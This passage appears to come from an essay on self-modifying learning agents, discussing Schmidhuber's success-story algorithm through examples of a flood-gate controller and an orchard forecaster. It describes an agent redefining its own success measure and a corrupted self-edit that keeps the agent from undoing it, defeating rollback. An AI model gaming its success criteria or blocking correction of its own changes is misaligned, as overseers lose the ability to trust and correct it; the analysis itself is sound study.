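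The agent also cannot use a test to decide whether to change what counts as success. Suppose an edit changes the definition of a flood from water in the streets to water above a mark on the gauge. The edit may look harmful under the old definition and excellent under the new one. The guarantee that the average score never falls applies only if the definition of the score stays the same. If the controller changes the definition after fifty edits, the agent could end up worse by both definitions, because the earlier edits may have raised the old score at the expense of the new one and the later edits may do the reverse.

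Undoing an edit can limit the damage when a test was misleading. In *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, Schmidhuber describes an agent that remains ready throughout its life to undo any modification it has made. The agent must keep a copy of whatever it changed. An orchard program that removes hypotheses to save computing time can store them on a disk and restore them later, as long as it also keeps the weather records from the nights in between, which it would need to update the restored credences. If it removed the hypotheses to save storage, keeping a copy would defeat the purpose.

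If the edited controller left the gates shut during a flood, restoring its old code and earlier credences won't repair the town. Wu and colleagues make the same point about resources that an agent has already spent and opportunities it would have met only on another path. It therefore matters whether an agent tests an edit before or after giving it control. An agent can run a new forecasting routine beside the old one for a year, without letting it control anything, and reject it with little harm done. The success-story algorithm gives the new version control from the start, so the agent learns about a bad edit by suffering its effects.

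An edit that corrupts the agent's beliefs can also keep the agent from undoing it, as when the controller that counts only the last fifty nights does not agree to restore the old count. A rule outside the agent's control could restore the old version whenever losses pass a set limit, but the flood might be the first loss large enough to trigger it.
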